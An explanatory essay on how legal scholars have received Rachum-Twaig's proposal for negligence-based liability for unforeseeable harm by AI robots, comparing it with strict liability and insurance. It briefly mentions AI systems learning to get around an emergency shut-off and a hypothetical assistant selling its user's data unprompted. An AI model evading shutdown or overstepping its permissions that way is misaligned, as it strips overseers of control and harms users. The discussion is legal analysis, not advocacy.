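# How AI liability scholarship has received Omri Rachum-Twaig's "Whose Robot Is It Anyway?"

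## What does the article argue, and what does it propose?

Omri Rachum-Twaig's *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), published in the University of Illinois Law Review, is about who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm that nobody could have foreseen. Rachum-Twaig, an Israeli legal scholar, argues that existing compensation rules work poorly for such harm and suggests adding three fixed duties: monitor the system, build in an emergency brake, and keep supporting and patching it after release. Courts would presume that anyone who broke these duties had been careless.

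According to the article's first note, in 2020 Rachum-Twaig had a doctorate in law from Tel Aviv University, taught there as an adjunct professor, and was a research fellow at the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to the center's profile *Omri Rachum-Twaig*, he also worked in a law firm's technology practice and held a professional certificate in information security. This background shows in the article's discussion of anomaly monitoring and patching, which are everyday work in computer security.

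Rachum-Twaig's proposals changed before publication. In an earlier project description, *Product Liability in the Age of Connected Devices and Artificial Intelligence*, he had in mind a duty of oversight, emergency "back-doors", duties of instruction and various insurance-based solutions. His draft of *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?*, in a Tel Aviv University listing dated 19 March 2019, already contained the three duties he published in 2020. The draft no longer proposed insurance, and its abstract included compulsory insurance among the inadequate solutions.

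### The ordinary rules

Tort law determines when one person must compensate another for harm outside a contract. Its default rule is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A typical case is a driver who hits a cyclist while reading messages. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), describes negligence as a general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable physical injuries. Most of the difficulties discussed below concern foreseeability. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, or at least its type.

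Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American lawyers usually treat products liability, the rules that make manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products, as a form of strict liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a claimant generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was already defective when it was sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The claimant need not prove that the seller was negligent.

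Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what their machines will do. Society could then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. Philosophers still dispute whether the gap exists, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, examines that question. Rachum-Twaig describes such a gap without using the phrase. He is more hopeful than Matthias because he tries to bridge it with negligence, one of tort law's most traditional concepts.

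### Which robots he means

Rachum-Twaig defines an AI-based robot as any non-human agent, physical or digital, running a program whose behaviour is inherently unexplainable or unforeseeable to humans. He follows the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey in counting purely digital systems as robots. His opening example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter posts. Microsoft shut it down in March 2016 after it produced racist and misogynistic tweets.

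He arrives at this definition by contrasting machine learning with older AI. In older AI, a designer wrote the instructions, and anyone could trace a decision back to them. In machine learning, the designer sets a goal and the program finds a way to reach it by repeated trial, so its programmers may not know how it did so. Rachum-Twaig accepts that predictability is a matter of degree. A program's behaviour is more predictable when it has a narrow goal in a simple setting, or when it is trained on examples that people have labelled. Vague goals, busy surroundings and continual learning make it less predictable.

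Rachum-Twaig borrows the legal scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn's remark that AI is a spectrum, and he writes only about the part of it that current doctrine inherently cannot handle. He accepts that existing law may be adequate where people supervise the system. He also concedes that his definition may not accurately describe the robots that existed when he wrote.

Autonomous vehicles fall largely outside the article's argument, although much of the literature is about them. A car drives under strict physical and legal rules towards a very specific goal, so at least some of its behaviour is predictable, or explainable afterwards. Rachum-Twaig does not believe that such cars are a representative case study, and he suggests that this may be why he reaches different conclusions from scholars who start with them. He later became less optimistic about cars. *Human Liability in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*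 (2025), which he wrote with Perl, found that foreseeability is a problem for negligence and products liability even where a human driver must be ready to take over, though shared control between driver and machine adds a separate difficulty in that setting.

Rachum-Twaig's definition is open to a charge of circularity. If an AI-based robot is by definition one whose behaviour people cannot foresee, rules built on foresight will necessarily fit it poorly. He leaves open the substantive question of how many real systems meet the definition. The definition also treats being unexplainable and being unforeseeable as alternatives, joined by "or". A system can be unexplainable while the harm it does is foreseeable, and only unforeseeability is a serious obstacle for tort law.

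### Why such robots are hard for tort law

Rachum-Twaig begins with the kinds of harm AI-based robots could cause. Products have mostly injured people and damaged property, but a robot could also pass its owner's medical and financial details to a stranger. In the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Interview with Omri Rachum-Twaig*, he gives the example of a personal assistant that sells its user's data because that is the most efficient way to finish an errand, though neither the user nor the designer told it to. Other robots might restrict someone's freedom, or cause financial loss without injuring anyone or damaging property. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have been less willing to entertain negligence claims for pure economic loss, whoever causes it, than for injury or property damage.

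The next difficulty is that a robot is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The law sometimes holds one person liable for another's acts, as it does employers for their employees' acts, and Rachum-Twaig considers extending this to machines. He relies on the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of American common law, under which a worker counts as an employee only if the employer controls, or has the right to control, how the worker does the job. It is doubtful that anyone has that kind of control over a program whose actions they cannot predict. He accepts that a diner that uses a robot to serve drinks may well be liable for what the robot does to its customers, but he expects many more cases in which no human has the relationship to the robot that the doctrine requires.

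He makes his boldest claim last, about foreseeability. He argues that if designers could predict every choice a machine would face and decide each one in advance, they would not need AI. They can add ground rules, such as a rule against killing, but enough rules to make all conduct foreseeable would defeat the purpose of machine learning.

Courts require only that a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, as Rachum-Twaig himself acknowledges. When a self-driving car runs a red light for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the resulting collision is still a foreseeable type of accident. But he argues that once AI-based robots reach their technological peak, they will be capable of causing almost any type of harm, and courts will then have two bad options. They can call all of it foreseeable, so that the requirement no longer limits liability and people pay for harm they could not have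 avoided, or they can call it unforeseeable and leave the victim with nothing. The dilemma is real if his prediction is right, but it seems overstated for a robot with a narrow job, such as serving drinks, because there are fairly few ways such a robot can hurt someone.

### What goes wrong in each doctrine

Products liability still covers some harms caused by robots. If a robot leaves the factory with a fault that departs from its maker's own specifications, the maker is liable, as for any other product. Claims are harder to make when the robot works as intended. Under the Restatement, a claimant who alleges a design defect must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the *foreseeable* risks of harm, and one who alleges a failure to warn must show that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such risks. Nobody can design against or warn about a danger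 that no one can describe, and the unexpected behaviour is part of what the customer bought.

Some courts instead judge a design by what ordinary consumers expect. Rachum-Twaig points out in a note that this test can work against the victim, because if the risks of AI count as foreseeable, consumers should have expected them too, and perhaps accepted them. Products liability also does not apply to companies that neither make nor sell a product, and companies supply much AI as a service.

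He then considers the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, a form of strict liability that applies even to those who take the utmost care. Judges weigh six factors: how high the risk is, how grave the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care could remove the danger, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. Rachum-Twaig thinks AI-based robots clearly meet only the third factor, because reasonable care could not remove the danger. The factor about place might also be met by a few uses, such as medical equipment that treats a patient with no human supervision. Otherwise he expects robots to be common, valuable and less harmful than the human-operated products they replace.

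That leaves negligence. Rachum-Twaig thinks it is fairly easy to say that designers, operators and users owe potential victims a duty of care, but much harder to show that they breached it. The usual test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a sunken barge, the *Anna C*, was at fault because its attendant had been away for twenty-one hours when it broke loose in New York Harbor. Hand weighed the burden of a precaution (B) against the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution for which B < P × L.

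In a hypothetical case, a designer could have spent $5,000 on a safeguard that would have prevented a $1 million accident, and the chance of that accident was somewhere between 0.1% and 2%. At the low end, the expected harm is $1,000, so leaving the safeguard out was reasonable. At the high end, it is $20,000, so leaving it out was careless. The threshold is 0.5%, and nobody knows whether the robot's risk is above or below it. Rachum-Twaig thinks the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B) are also obscure. If no one can say what might go wrong, no one can identify the precaution that was needed, and the court ends up asking whether the defendant should have used the robot at all.

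This argument proves a little less than Rachum-Twaig wants. Hand had no figures either. He used the algebra to make the idea clearer, then reasoned from a crowded wartime harbour, short January days and the constant shifting of barges. Courts have always worked with rough probabilities. Rachum-Twaig also finds it very plausible that AI products will do less harm than human-operated ones, so he must have some idea of P, at least for robots as a class. His objection is strongest for a new type of harm from a system with no track record.

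Rachum-Twaig's remaining worry about negligence is causation. If the robot's act was unforeseeable, a court may find that it broke the causal chain between the human's choice and the victim's injury. He also rejects strict liability and no-fault mandatory insurance as general regimes, largely because he thinks nobody is well placed to estimate the risk.

### The three duties

Rachum-Twaig's remedy keeps negligence but changes what the claimant has to show. He calls the three duties supplementary rules because they are meant to add to existing law. They apply only where harm caused by a robot raises the problems of agency or foreseeability, and current doctrine governs all other cases.

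The monitoring duty rests on an idea from network security. Defenders there face attacks that nobody has seen before, so they record normal traffic patterns and raise an alarm when something departs from them. A designer or operator could monitor a robot in the same way without understanding why it behaves as it does. An alarm would trigger a duty to inform potential victims. Rachum-Twaig also wants the monitoring to protect the personal data of people around the robot, which will not be simple when the robot is in someone's home.

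The emergency brake is a way to shut the robot down or make it "unintelligent at the press of a button". Designers would have to include it from the start. Users or operators could then use it, and a company that monitors its robots might have to stop them remotely. Rachum-Twaig concedes that a brake may not always be possible and that some robots might learn to get around it.

The proposed support and patching requirement builds on monitoring. Manufacturers already have some duties to warn about or recall products after sale. But two copies of a learning robot may come to behave differently as each meets different people and data, so a fault in one is weak evidence of a fault in the other. Designers would have to draw what inferences they can from the monitoring records, statistically or case by case, and recall and patch robots accordingly.

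The duties fall on whoever is better placed to carry them out. Rachum-Twaig names designers, operators (such as a spa that offers robot massages) and end-users. End-users' dealings with a robot shape its later behaviour and may make them liable to third parties. It is hard to see how the presumption would apply to them, because an ordinary household cannot run anomaly detection or write a patch, and the designer must supply the brake.

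If the responsible party breaches the rules, courts would presume it was negligent, so the claimant would not have to prove what it could have foreseen. A party that meets the rules would get what Rachum-Twaig calls a quasi-safe harbour. It would not face products liability, but the claimant could still sue in negligence and try to prove actual carelessness, perhaps using the monitoring records. Rachum-Twaig acknowledges and accepts that some victims would lose. He disagrees with the legal scholar David Vladeck, who would have all harm from AI compensated.

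### The locked-in resident

In one of Rachum-Twaig's examples, a home-safety robot that controls who may enter a house mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks that person in. The example is a good test of the duties, though he does not apply them to it himself.

If the designer built no emergency brake, that omission is a breach and negligence is presumed, so the resident would not have to show that anyone could have anticipated this particular mistake. Rachum-Twaig adds that a court could treat the omission as a design defect under products liability. That route may be closed here, because products liability covers injury to people and damage to property, and this resident has lost only some hours of freedom. The presumption may not solve this problem either. Rachum-Twaig offers his framework for harms that raise the agency and foreseeability problems, and nowhere says that it widens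 the kinds of harm for which courts award damages. The first of his three difficulties therefore remains largely unresolved.

If the robot had a brake and the designer had met the other duties too, products liability would no longer apply and the resident would have to prove that somebody was careless. If records showed that the operator received an alarm at nine in the evening and ignored it until morning, the resident would have a decent case against the operator. If another family member stood beside the button and never pressed it, the question would be whether that person was careless. Rachum-Twaig warns that a careless shut-down may itself be negligent. A remote operator could be liable, for example, for switching off a home-security robot while a real burglar is at the door.

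The case is harder if the robot has a working brake but has missed a patch unrelated to locks. The designer has broken a duty, but the breach did not cause the harm. Rachum-Twaig does not say whether the presumption covers causation as well as carelessness, or whether a designer who meets two of the three duties gets any protection.

### What he leaves unsettled

Rachum-Twaig does not say whether a defendant can rebut the presumption. He writes in the introduction that failing to follow the rules "would lead to liability", which sounds final, but the word "presumption" usually suggests that rebuttal is possible. If defendants cannot rebut it, the scheme comes close to strict liability for anyone who breaches the rules. If they can, they will argue that they took reasonable care in other ways, and courts will again have to decide the question that he thinks they cannot decide.

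The article is also inconsistent about the burden of proof. In the introduction, and again when setting out his model, Rachum-Twaig says that once a defendant complies, the claimant must prove negligence. His summary, *Liability for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Robots*, repeats this. Yet on the article's last page he writes that a designer who includes the emergency brake "may shift the burden back to the designer". This is probably a slip, because his other statements all put the burden on the claimant, and a safe harbour that left complying designers to prove they were not negligent would be a poor reward for complying.

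Rachum-Twaig also does not name the body that would write the standards. The early project description mentioned statutory duties and self-regulation as possible forms, but the published article has only "clear rules or best practices", which would take effect if someone adopted them. Someone would still have to decide how sensitive the monitoring must be and how quickly a patch must follow an alarm. Those decisions involve weighing the cost of a precaution against a risk that is hard to estimate, so part of the Hand problem moves from the courts to whoever sets the standards. A regulator could at least revise its answer as the monitoring data came in. Rachum-Twaig's brief economic rationale is that the duties put people in a position to learn about the risks and guard against them, and he leaves the full theoretical justification to other work. A later chapter, Rachum-Twaig and Somech's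 *Robots in a Civilized Society* (2022), is about a different question, whether the law should require robots to follow social norms.

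## Who has cited the article, and is its view of foreseeability accepted?

At least three later works cite *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* Two cite it mainly for its diagnosis of tort law's problems, and one cites it in a single sentence for the idea of supplementary rules. None discusses the three duties. Scholars also disagree about the article's premise that learning machines can do harm nobody could have foreseen. Much of that disagreement is about how specifically a court should describe the harm.

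### The citations

Shrestha relies on the article most, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, a comment in volume 29 of the George Mason Law Review. She cites Rachum-Twaig in eighteen of her 217 notes, nearly all of them in her survey of the problem. She adopts his claims that programmers may not know how a program reached its goal, that both its actions and the resulting harm may be unforeseeable, and that there may be no human principal (a person on whose behalf the machine acts). She also uses two of his examples, the assistant that reveals its owner's medical details and the security robot that locks someone in. She leaves out his concession that AI-based robots will often cause perfectly foreseeable harm.

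Shrestha complains that legal scholars often discuss all machines with AI software as one group. Rachum-Twaig is the only legal scholar she cites in that sentence, though for a different part of it. The complaint does not apply to him, because he writes about only part of the AI spectrum. He sets out most of the limits on his scope on page 1148, which Shrestha cites for another point.

Shrestha also cites page 1164 twice for the claim that strict liability would discourage innovation, and once for the claim that manufacturers might then invest less in safety. Rachum-Twaig mentions neither effect there. He writes that strict liability "may lead to suboptimal activity levels of designers" because they lack information. In the economics of tort law, an activity level is how much of something people do, not how carefully they do it. A designer who cannot estimate the cost of claims may build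 too few robots, which could well reduce innovation, so Shrestha's first claim is a reasonable extension of his point. Her second claim is about how carefully manufacturers act, and nothing he says about strict liability on that page supports it.

Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024) cite the article for its proposal in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms*, which offers companies a questionnaire for judging their exposure to claims, partly in light of the AI Liability Directive. The directive was a 2022 European Commission proposal, later withdrawn, to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. They write that research suggests a need for "supplemental rules" specific to an industry, domain or use. This describes the proposal loosely, since Rachum-Twaig's three duties are general. Their questionnaire includes questions about kill switches, remote shutdown,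 automatic updates and monitoring after release, but they do not cite him there, and these are common safety measures. Their reference list gives the article's title without its author, so a search for his name would miss the citation.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, cites page 1164 of Rachum-Twaig's article in a "see also" note for the view that neither operators nor developers can know which precautions would be enough. This is a fair summary of how Rachum-Twaig describes the problem. Abungu then argues that scholars who reason this way have overlooked how developers themselves help make AI unpredictable.

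### Shrestha's alternative

Shrestha distinguishes automated AI from autonomous AI. Automated AI follows instructions that people wrote in advance, like a thermostat that turns on the cooling above 75°F. Autonomous AI learns from data and chooses its own means, like the Google program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. She would keep ordinary tort law for automated AI, because its harms trace back to human design. For autonomous AI, she would have courts compare the manufacturer's influence on the machine with the user's.

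Courts would weigh four factors: whether the harm was foreseeable, what precautions each party took, how long each controlled and trained the system, and what was customary in the place and industry. In Shrestha's example, an AI physician that a hospital has used for twenty years gives a coma patient a fatal overdose. The manufacturer has updated the software only once, ten years earlier. Shrestha suggests that most of the factors could count against the hospital, which knew the system was administering drugs, could have asked doctors to approve higher doses, and had controlled the system for two decades.

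Shrestha treats the single update as evidence that the manufacturer had little influence. Rachum-Twaig's patching duty could lead to the opposite result, because a manufacturer that had stopped monitoring and patching its product could face a presumption of negligence. Shrestha's test creates an awkward incentive, since a manufacturer could reduce its share of the influence by neglecting what it sold. She also writes, in what looks like a slip, that it would weigh further against the hospital if other manufacturers in the industry do send their systems new information.

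Her first factor is foreseeability, which works badly for such machines according to the diagnosis she has borrowed. She avoids some of the difficulty by asking whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, regardless of how the machine reasoned. This works for the overdose, which is an obvious danger of letting a machine give drugs. Where the risk was highly unforeseeable, she would give less weight to precautions and more to the other factors, so how long each party controlled the machine could decide the case. It is hard to see why that should determine who pays, since owning a machine for a long time is not careless.

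### Did developers choose the unpredictability?

Abungu starts from abstraction, the engineering practice of specifying a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. In one example, taken from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, the designer of a coffee machine thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the beans come from. Abungu argues that AI developers similarly set a goal and use training to find the most accurate rules, without considering whether anyone can understand those rules. They could use decision trees or hand-written rules, which people can read, but usually choose not to because these perform worse. Developers also choose to make systems autonomous. In reinforcement learning, for instance, they specify a reward and leave the system to work out how to obtain it.

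Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they built in. Abungu rejects the defense that building AI this way is reasonable because every serious company does it, noting that American courts have long held that a whole industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care. Abungu also rejects the defense that the companies spend heavily on making their models easier to interpret, and regards that spending as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first.

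Rachum-Twaig could accept most of these facts, since he too thinks useful machine learning comes with unpredictability. He infers that a society that wants such robots must accept a good deal of unpredictability, while Abungu infers that developers should answer for it. Abungu's conclusion is fairer, but the argument does not show that anyone could have foreseen a particular harm, because a developer who deliberately gives up the ability to predict a system still cannot predict it. It is also not always clear what a careful developer should have done instead. For many tasks, a decision tree would not work, and the real alternative is then not to build the system. Rachum-Twaig feared that negligence cases would come down to that all-or-nothing choice.

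The argument is more persuasive as a reason for shifting the burden of proof. Abungu points out that courts have sometimes done this where a defendant's own conduct made evidence hard to obtain, and cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). In that Californian case, a father and son drowned, unseen, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the sign the law required when there was no lifeguard. The court required the owners to prove that their breach had not caused the deaths. Rachum-Twaig doesn't say whether his presumption covers causation as well as carelessness. The case suggests that it should, because a designer who kept no monitoring records would be in much the same position as the motel's owners.

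Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, thinks that calling AI "autonomous", "unexplainable" and "unpredictable" can mislead people who are assessing whether existing liability rules are adequate. Kim argues that harm arises through particular applications of AI, not from AI systems by themselves, and that the main difficulty is that causation is spread widely across human conduct.

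Kim's diagnosis is a useful correction to the word "inherently" in Rachum-Twaig's definition. A program that could in principle do almost anything may in practice be scheduling hospital operations, and whoever gave it that job can list many of the ways scheduling can go wrong. But this does not make claims easy to win, because a patient may not be able to find out whether the data supplier, the developer or the hospital caused an error, even if all three could have foreseen it.

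Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, agrees with Rachum-Twaig that foreseeability is central to tort law, and says that claimants need it for negligence, products liability and strict liability. Lior also observes that AI companies often claim not to know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Even if a company cannot explain a decision afterwards, it may have been able to foresee the harm. For example, an employer may not know which details in a CV led its software to reject women, but it can still foresee that software trained on past hiring decisions may repeat past discrimination.

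### How specifically must anyone foresee the harm?

Narayanan and Potkewitz's list of AI mishaps includes a pet parrot that fooled an Amazon Alexa device into making unauthorised purchases in 2017. Few people would have predicted that a parrot would do this, but unauthorised purchases are an obvious risk of a device that takes orders by voice. American courts generally ask whether the harm was of the same general nature as the risk the defendant created, which favours the parrot's owner. But Abungu notes that a claim can fail because an unexpected chain of events led to the harm.

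Several scholars would judge foreseeability in AI cases by the general type of harm. According to Abungu, Maarten Herbosch's *Liability of AI Agents* (2025) argues that negligence can still apply as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch therefore wants targeted refinements to tort law rather than an overhaul. Abungu reports a similar view from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk.

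Rachum-Twaig's best answer is that if learning systems come to cause new types of harm, as he predicts, a test that counts them all as foreseeable is no use to courts. Almost any event is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. In a note, he refers to the legal scholar George Triantis, who distinguished four levels of abstraction for describing an unexpected rise in market costs. Rachum-Twaig thinks that choosing the right level is partly a technical question and partly a normative one.

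He is right about this, but so far there is less evidence for his prediction about new types of harm. Narayanan and Potkewitz list car crashes, bad advice on cancer treatment, biased lending and a mistranslation that led to an arrest. These are mostly familiar harms caused in new ways. New types of harm also soon become foreseeable. After the Tay episode, Microsoft said it could not fully predict how people would misuse such a system, but any company that later released a chatbot that learned from strangers had Tay as a warning. The foreseeability problem is therefore worst for the first people to suffer a new type of harm.

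Rachum-Twaig's prediction looks more plausible for general-purpose AI agents than for the robot waiters and masseuses in his examples. Abungu describes agents that operate websites, write code and coordinate sub-agents, and mentions a 2025 experiment in which an AI system ran a shop for a month. A list of everything such a system might do wrong would be very long, and some entries would be too vague to help anyone choose a precaution.

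Abungu's own proposal shows how hard it is to separate foreseeable injuries from unforeseeable ones. When deciding whether a developer owed the victim a duty of care, courts would treat as foreseeable any personal injury to anyone from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an agent (misalignment is, roughly, behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). It is hard to think of an injury by an agent that this would exclude, so foreseeability would barely limit liability at that stage, as Rachum-Twaig warned. Abungu accepts this because foreseeability would still limit liability later in the case, when the jury decides whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness.

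### Duty or breach?

Rachum-Twaig and Abungu also disagree about where the obstacle lies in a negligence case. Rachum-Twaig locates it at the breach stage, while Abungu thinks the duty stage is the more urgent problem. Abungu cites a survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, which found that American courts nearly always consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it at that stage. In other states, judges may look closely at the particular facts and dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. Kentucky changed its approach largely because judges had been doing this too often.

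Abungu imagines a hospital AI agent that gives a heart patient too low a priority for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state whose courts ask whether the particular facts were foreseeable, the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen this exact failure, and might win without a trial. Abungu's broad category would prevent that. Rachum-Twaig covers this obstacle in a short paragraph and probably underestimates it.

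But Abungu's reform would only get the patient's family to a jury, which would then have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Abungu is confident that juries can do this, because they have long decided complicated scientific cases. This does not fully answer Rachum-Twaig, because the quantities in Hand's test may be unknown even if the jury understands the technology well. Rachum-Twaig adds that the difficulty remains even if foreseeability is not formally part of the test for breach, because the court must still weigh precautions against risks.

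Abungu borrows Cardi's example of two drunk drivers, one of whom hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. The drivers are equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers. Jurors can reach that conclusion because everyone knows roughly how dangerous drunk driving is. They don't have that common knowledge about a new AI agent, although test results and records of earlier incidents could supply some of it. The records kept under Rachum-Twaig's monitoring duty would also help.

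Abungu considers only personal injury. Rachum-Twaig's case is stronger for losses of privacy, freedom or money, and Abungu's proposal does nothing for those victims.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap arises because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control. Abungu's argument makes blame seem less unfair, at least for developers, because they chose to give up some of their control. Kim holds that humans can and should retain agency. If causation is as widely distributed as Kim says, the difficulty may be that too many people contributed to the harm. Shrestha would assign responsibility according to influence, but she concedes that in some cases no defendant would be liable.

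Rachum-Twaig can largely accept Matthias's premise about prediction. Breaching any of the three duties he proposes is ordinary human conduct, which people can avoid without knowing what the robot will do next. If the duties are practicable, they narrow the gap considerably, but it remains where everyone has met them and the robot still does something unforeseeable.

Whether the law should make someone pay in such a case depends partly on the purpose of liability. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu discusses, argue that negligence liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to produce extra precautions, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that it may still encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models, and that helping injured people obtain redress is worthwhile in itself. The first argument is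 plausible where a more transparent model would perform nearly as well. The second supports compensating victims whether or not anyone was careless, which negligence law does not do.

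## How does the proposal compare with strict liability and insurance?

Strict liability and no-fault insurance can both compensate a victim when nobody was careless. Rachum-Twaig rejects them as general solutions, mainly because he thinks nobody knows enough about the risks of AI-based robots to make either work. His argument is stronger against some versions of these schemes than others, and the monitoring duty he proposes partly undermines it.

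### Does anyone know the risk?

Rachum-Twaig takes his test for strict liability from the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff. Under their test, liability falls on the party "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" between accidents and precautions and to act on the result. Early products liability law rested on the assumption that this party was the manufacturer. A company that makes ladders, for example, knows more than its customers about how ladders fail and can change the design.

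With AI-based robots there may be no such party. Rachum-Twaig expects that when a robot's behaviour is unforeseeable, designers, operators and users will often be equally ignorant, so the test won't identify any of them. It can still identify someone when one side knows more, as when a clinic that operates a medical robot understands the procedure better than the patient does.

He supports this with the work of the economist Steven Shavell, who favoured strict liability where injurers understand the risk and victims do not. Rachum-Twaig infers that if both sides are equally ignorant, strict liability will be inefficient, "or no more efficient than" the alternatives. These are very different conclusions, because if strict liability is merely no more efficient, efficiency gives no reason to reject it, and victims would have good reason to prefer it.

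Not knowing the risk also seems to be a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability. Under either rule, a company has to estimate the risk when it chooses its precautions. Only negligence also requires a court to estimate it, to decide whether the company chose well, and Rachum-Twaig himself says that courts will often be unable to do this.

A company also does not need to foresee each accident to budget for accidents. Suppose 10,000 home robots cause twenty accidents a year at an average cost of $50,000, and nobody can explain any of them. The total is $1 million a year, or $100 per robot. Under strict liability, the maker could add that amount to what it charges, and it would gain from any change that prevented the accidents for less, even if it never learned why they happened. The ignorance objection is therefore strongest in a product's first years, or for rare and enormous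 losses, when past claims are a poor guide.

### Shavell's argument about information

How much a company knows about risk also depends on how much it investigates. According to Rachum-Twaig, Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability will always lead injurers to obtain the optimal amount of information about risk. The intuition is that a company that pays for every accident saves money by finding out which ones it can prevent cheaply, so it will keep investigating until more research would cost more than it is likely to save.

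Rachum-Twaig replies that for AI-based robots the information may be technologically impossible to get. Making designers pay for lacking it would then produce no knowledge and might distort how many robots they build.

This is a good reply if the information is unobtainable, but the monitoring duty assumes that some of it can be obtained. Rachum-Twaig acknowledges that monitoring may leave a designer or operator better placed than the victim to assess risks and prevent harm, which would support strict liability. It may also give the monitoring party enough control over the robot for vicarious liability, the kind employers bear for their employees. So his objection is provisional for some robots, and strict liability could eventually replace the three duties.

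A follower of Shavell could then ask why the law should impose a monitoring duty, since strict liability would already give companies a reason to monitor. The best answer draws on Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which defends negligence on other grounds. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of tort liability discourages leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A claimant's lawyer can use an internal report on a danger as evidence against the company. Strict liability should reduce this problem, because the claimant no longer has to show what the company knew, but the company's records may still be the only proof that its system caused the harm. Under a fixed monitoring duty, a company is in breach if it fails to look for risks. Rachum-Twaig does not make this argument, though it may be the best one for the duty he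 proposes.

A company would still be tempted to choose a monitor that satisfies the rule but detects very little, because claimants could use the monitoring records to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the event is not enough, and that government institutions or neutral experts must check in advance whether developers are investigating properly.

### The case against no-fault insurance

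No-fault mandatory insurance is best known from motoring. Drivers must buy cover, the scheme pays injured people regardless of blame, and victims lose some of their right to sue. New Zealand, Israel and several American jurisdictions have such schemes. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended a similar one for certain categories of robots, backed by a compensation fund. Rachum-Twaig concedes that no-fault insurance "takes much of the sting out" of the problem, since nobody has to prove foreseeability or find a human behind the robot, but he has four objections to it.

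One of Rachum-Twaig's objections to no-fault insurance is that people who do not pay for the accidents they cause may take less care. This is his weakest objection, and he partly withdraws it. Researchers disagree about whether no-fault motoring schemes lead to more accidents, and he doubts that deterrence is relevant to robots whose behaviour people cannot foresee. But if deterrence is irrelevant for that reason, it is hard to see what negligence liability would deter in the same cases.

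Rachum-Twaig is more worried about borders. He argues that an insurance scheme that replaces tort law needs very wide adoption, and that a robot may have an American manufacturer, a British operator and a Japanese user. He thinks getting all the relevant countries to join is politically impossible. This is a serious obstacle for purely digital robots, but it seems overstated for physical ones, because a country can run a no-fault scheme for injuries on its roads without the consent of the countries that built the cars. His own proposal also has a border problem, because a patching duty enacted in one country has to bind a designer in another.

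An insurance scheme also needs someone to pay the premiums. Requiring all motorists to buy insurance is fairly easy to justify because, as a group, they both cause and suffer most car accidents. The designers, operators and users of robots are not a group in that sense. Rachum-Twaig calls the European Parliament's choice of manufacturers or owners as the payers arbitrary and says it may be more efficient to divide the cost in some other way. This is hardly a reason to have no scheme, though it does mean the payers should be chosen carefully.

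Rachum-Twaig's best objection to insurance is that unfamiliar harms and unforeseeable behaviour would make premiums almost impossible to calculate. Ramakrishnan sees a similar difficulty in insuring foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents, because people can misuse or modify them in so many ways. Ramakrishnan draws a comparison with *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which California's highest court doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknown hazards in every product that might be used with theirs. Still, insurers can cope with poor information by capping what they pay, excluding some losses and changing the premium each year as claims come in. Monitoring records would also give them better data.

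Rachum-Twaig makes two exceptions. He would definitely consider no-fault insurance for autonomous vehicles, which resemble ordinary cars in the relevant ways, and he notes that Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have proposed it for when autonomous vehicles cause all car accidents. He also thinks it feasible for medical robots in countries with compulsory health insurance or collective health benefits. According to Ramakrishnan, most writing on AI liability has been about self-driving cars and medical devices, so the exceptions cover much of the field.

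### Other ways to pay for blameless accidents

David Vladeck's position is the furthest from Rachum-Twaig's. He holds that the law should compensate every type of harm AI causes, because otherwise users and consumers would go without a remedy. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, describe his scheme as essentially insurance run by the courts. A court that could not establish fault would infer liability from the bad outcome. Vladeck also considered giving autonomous vehicles legal personality, so that each would carry its own compulsory insurance.

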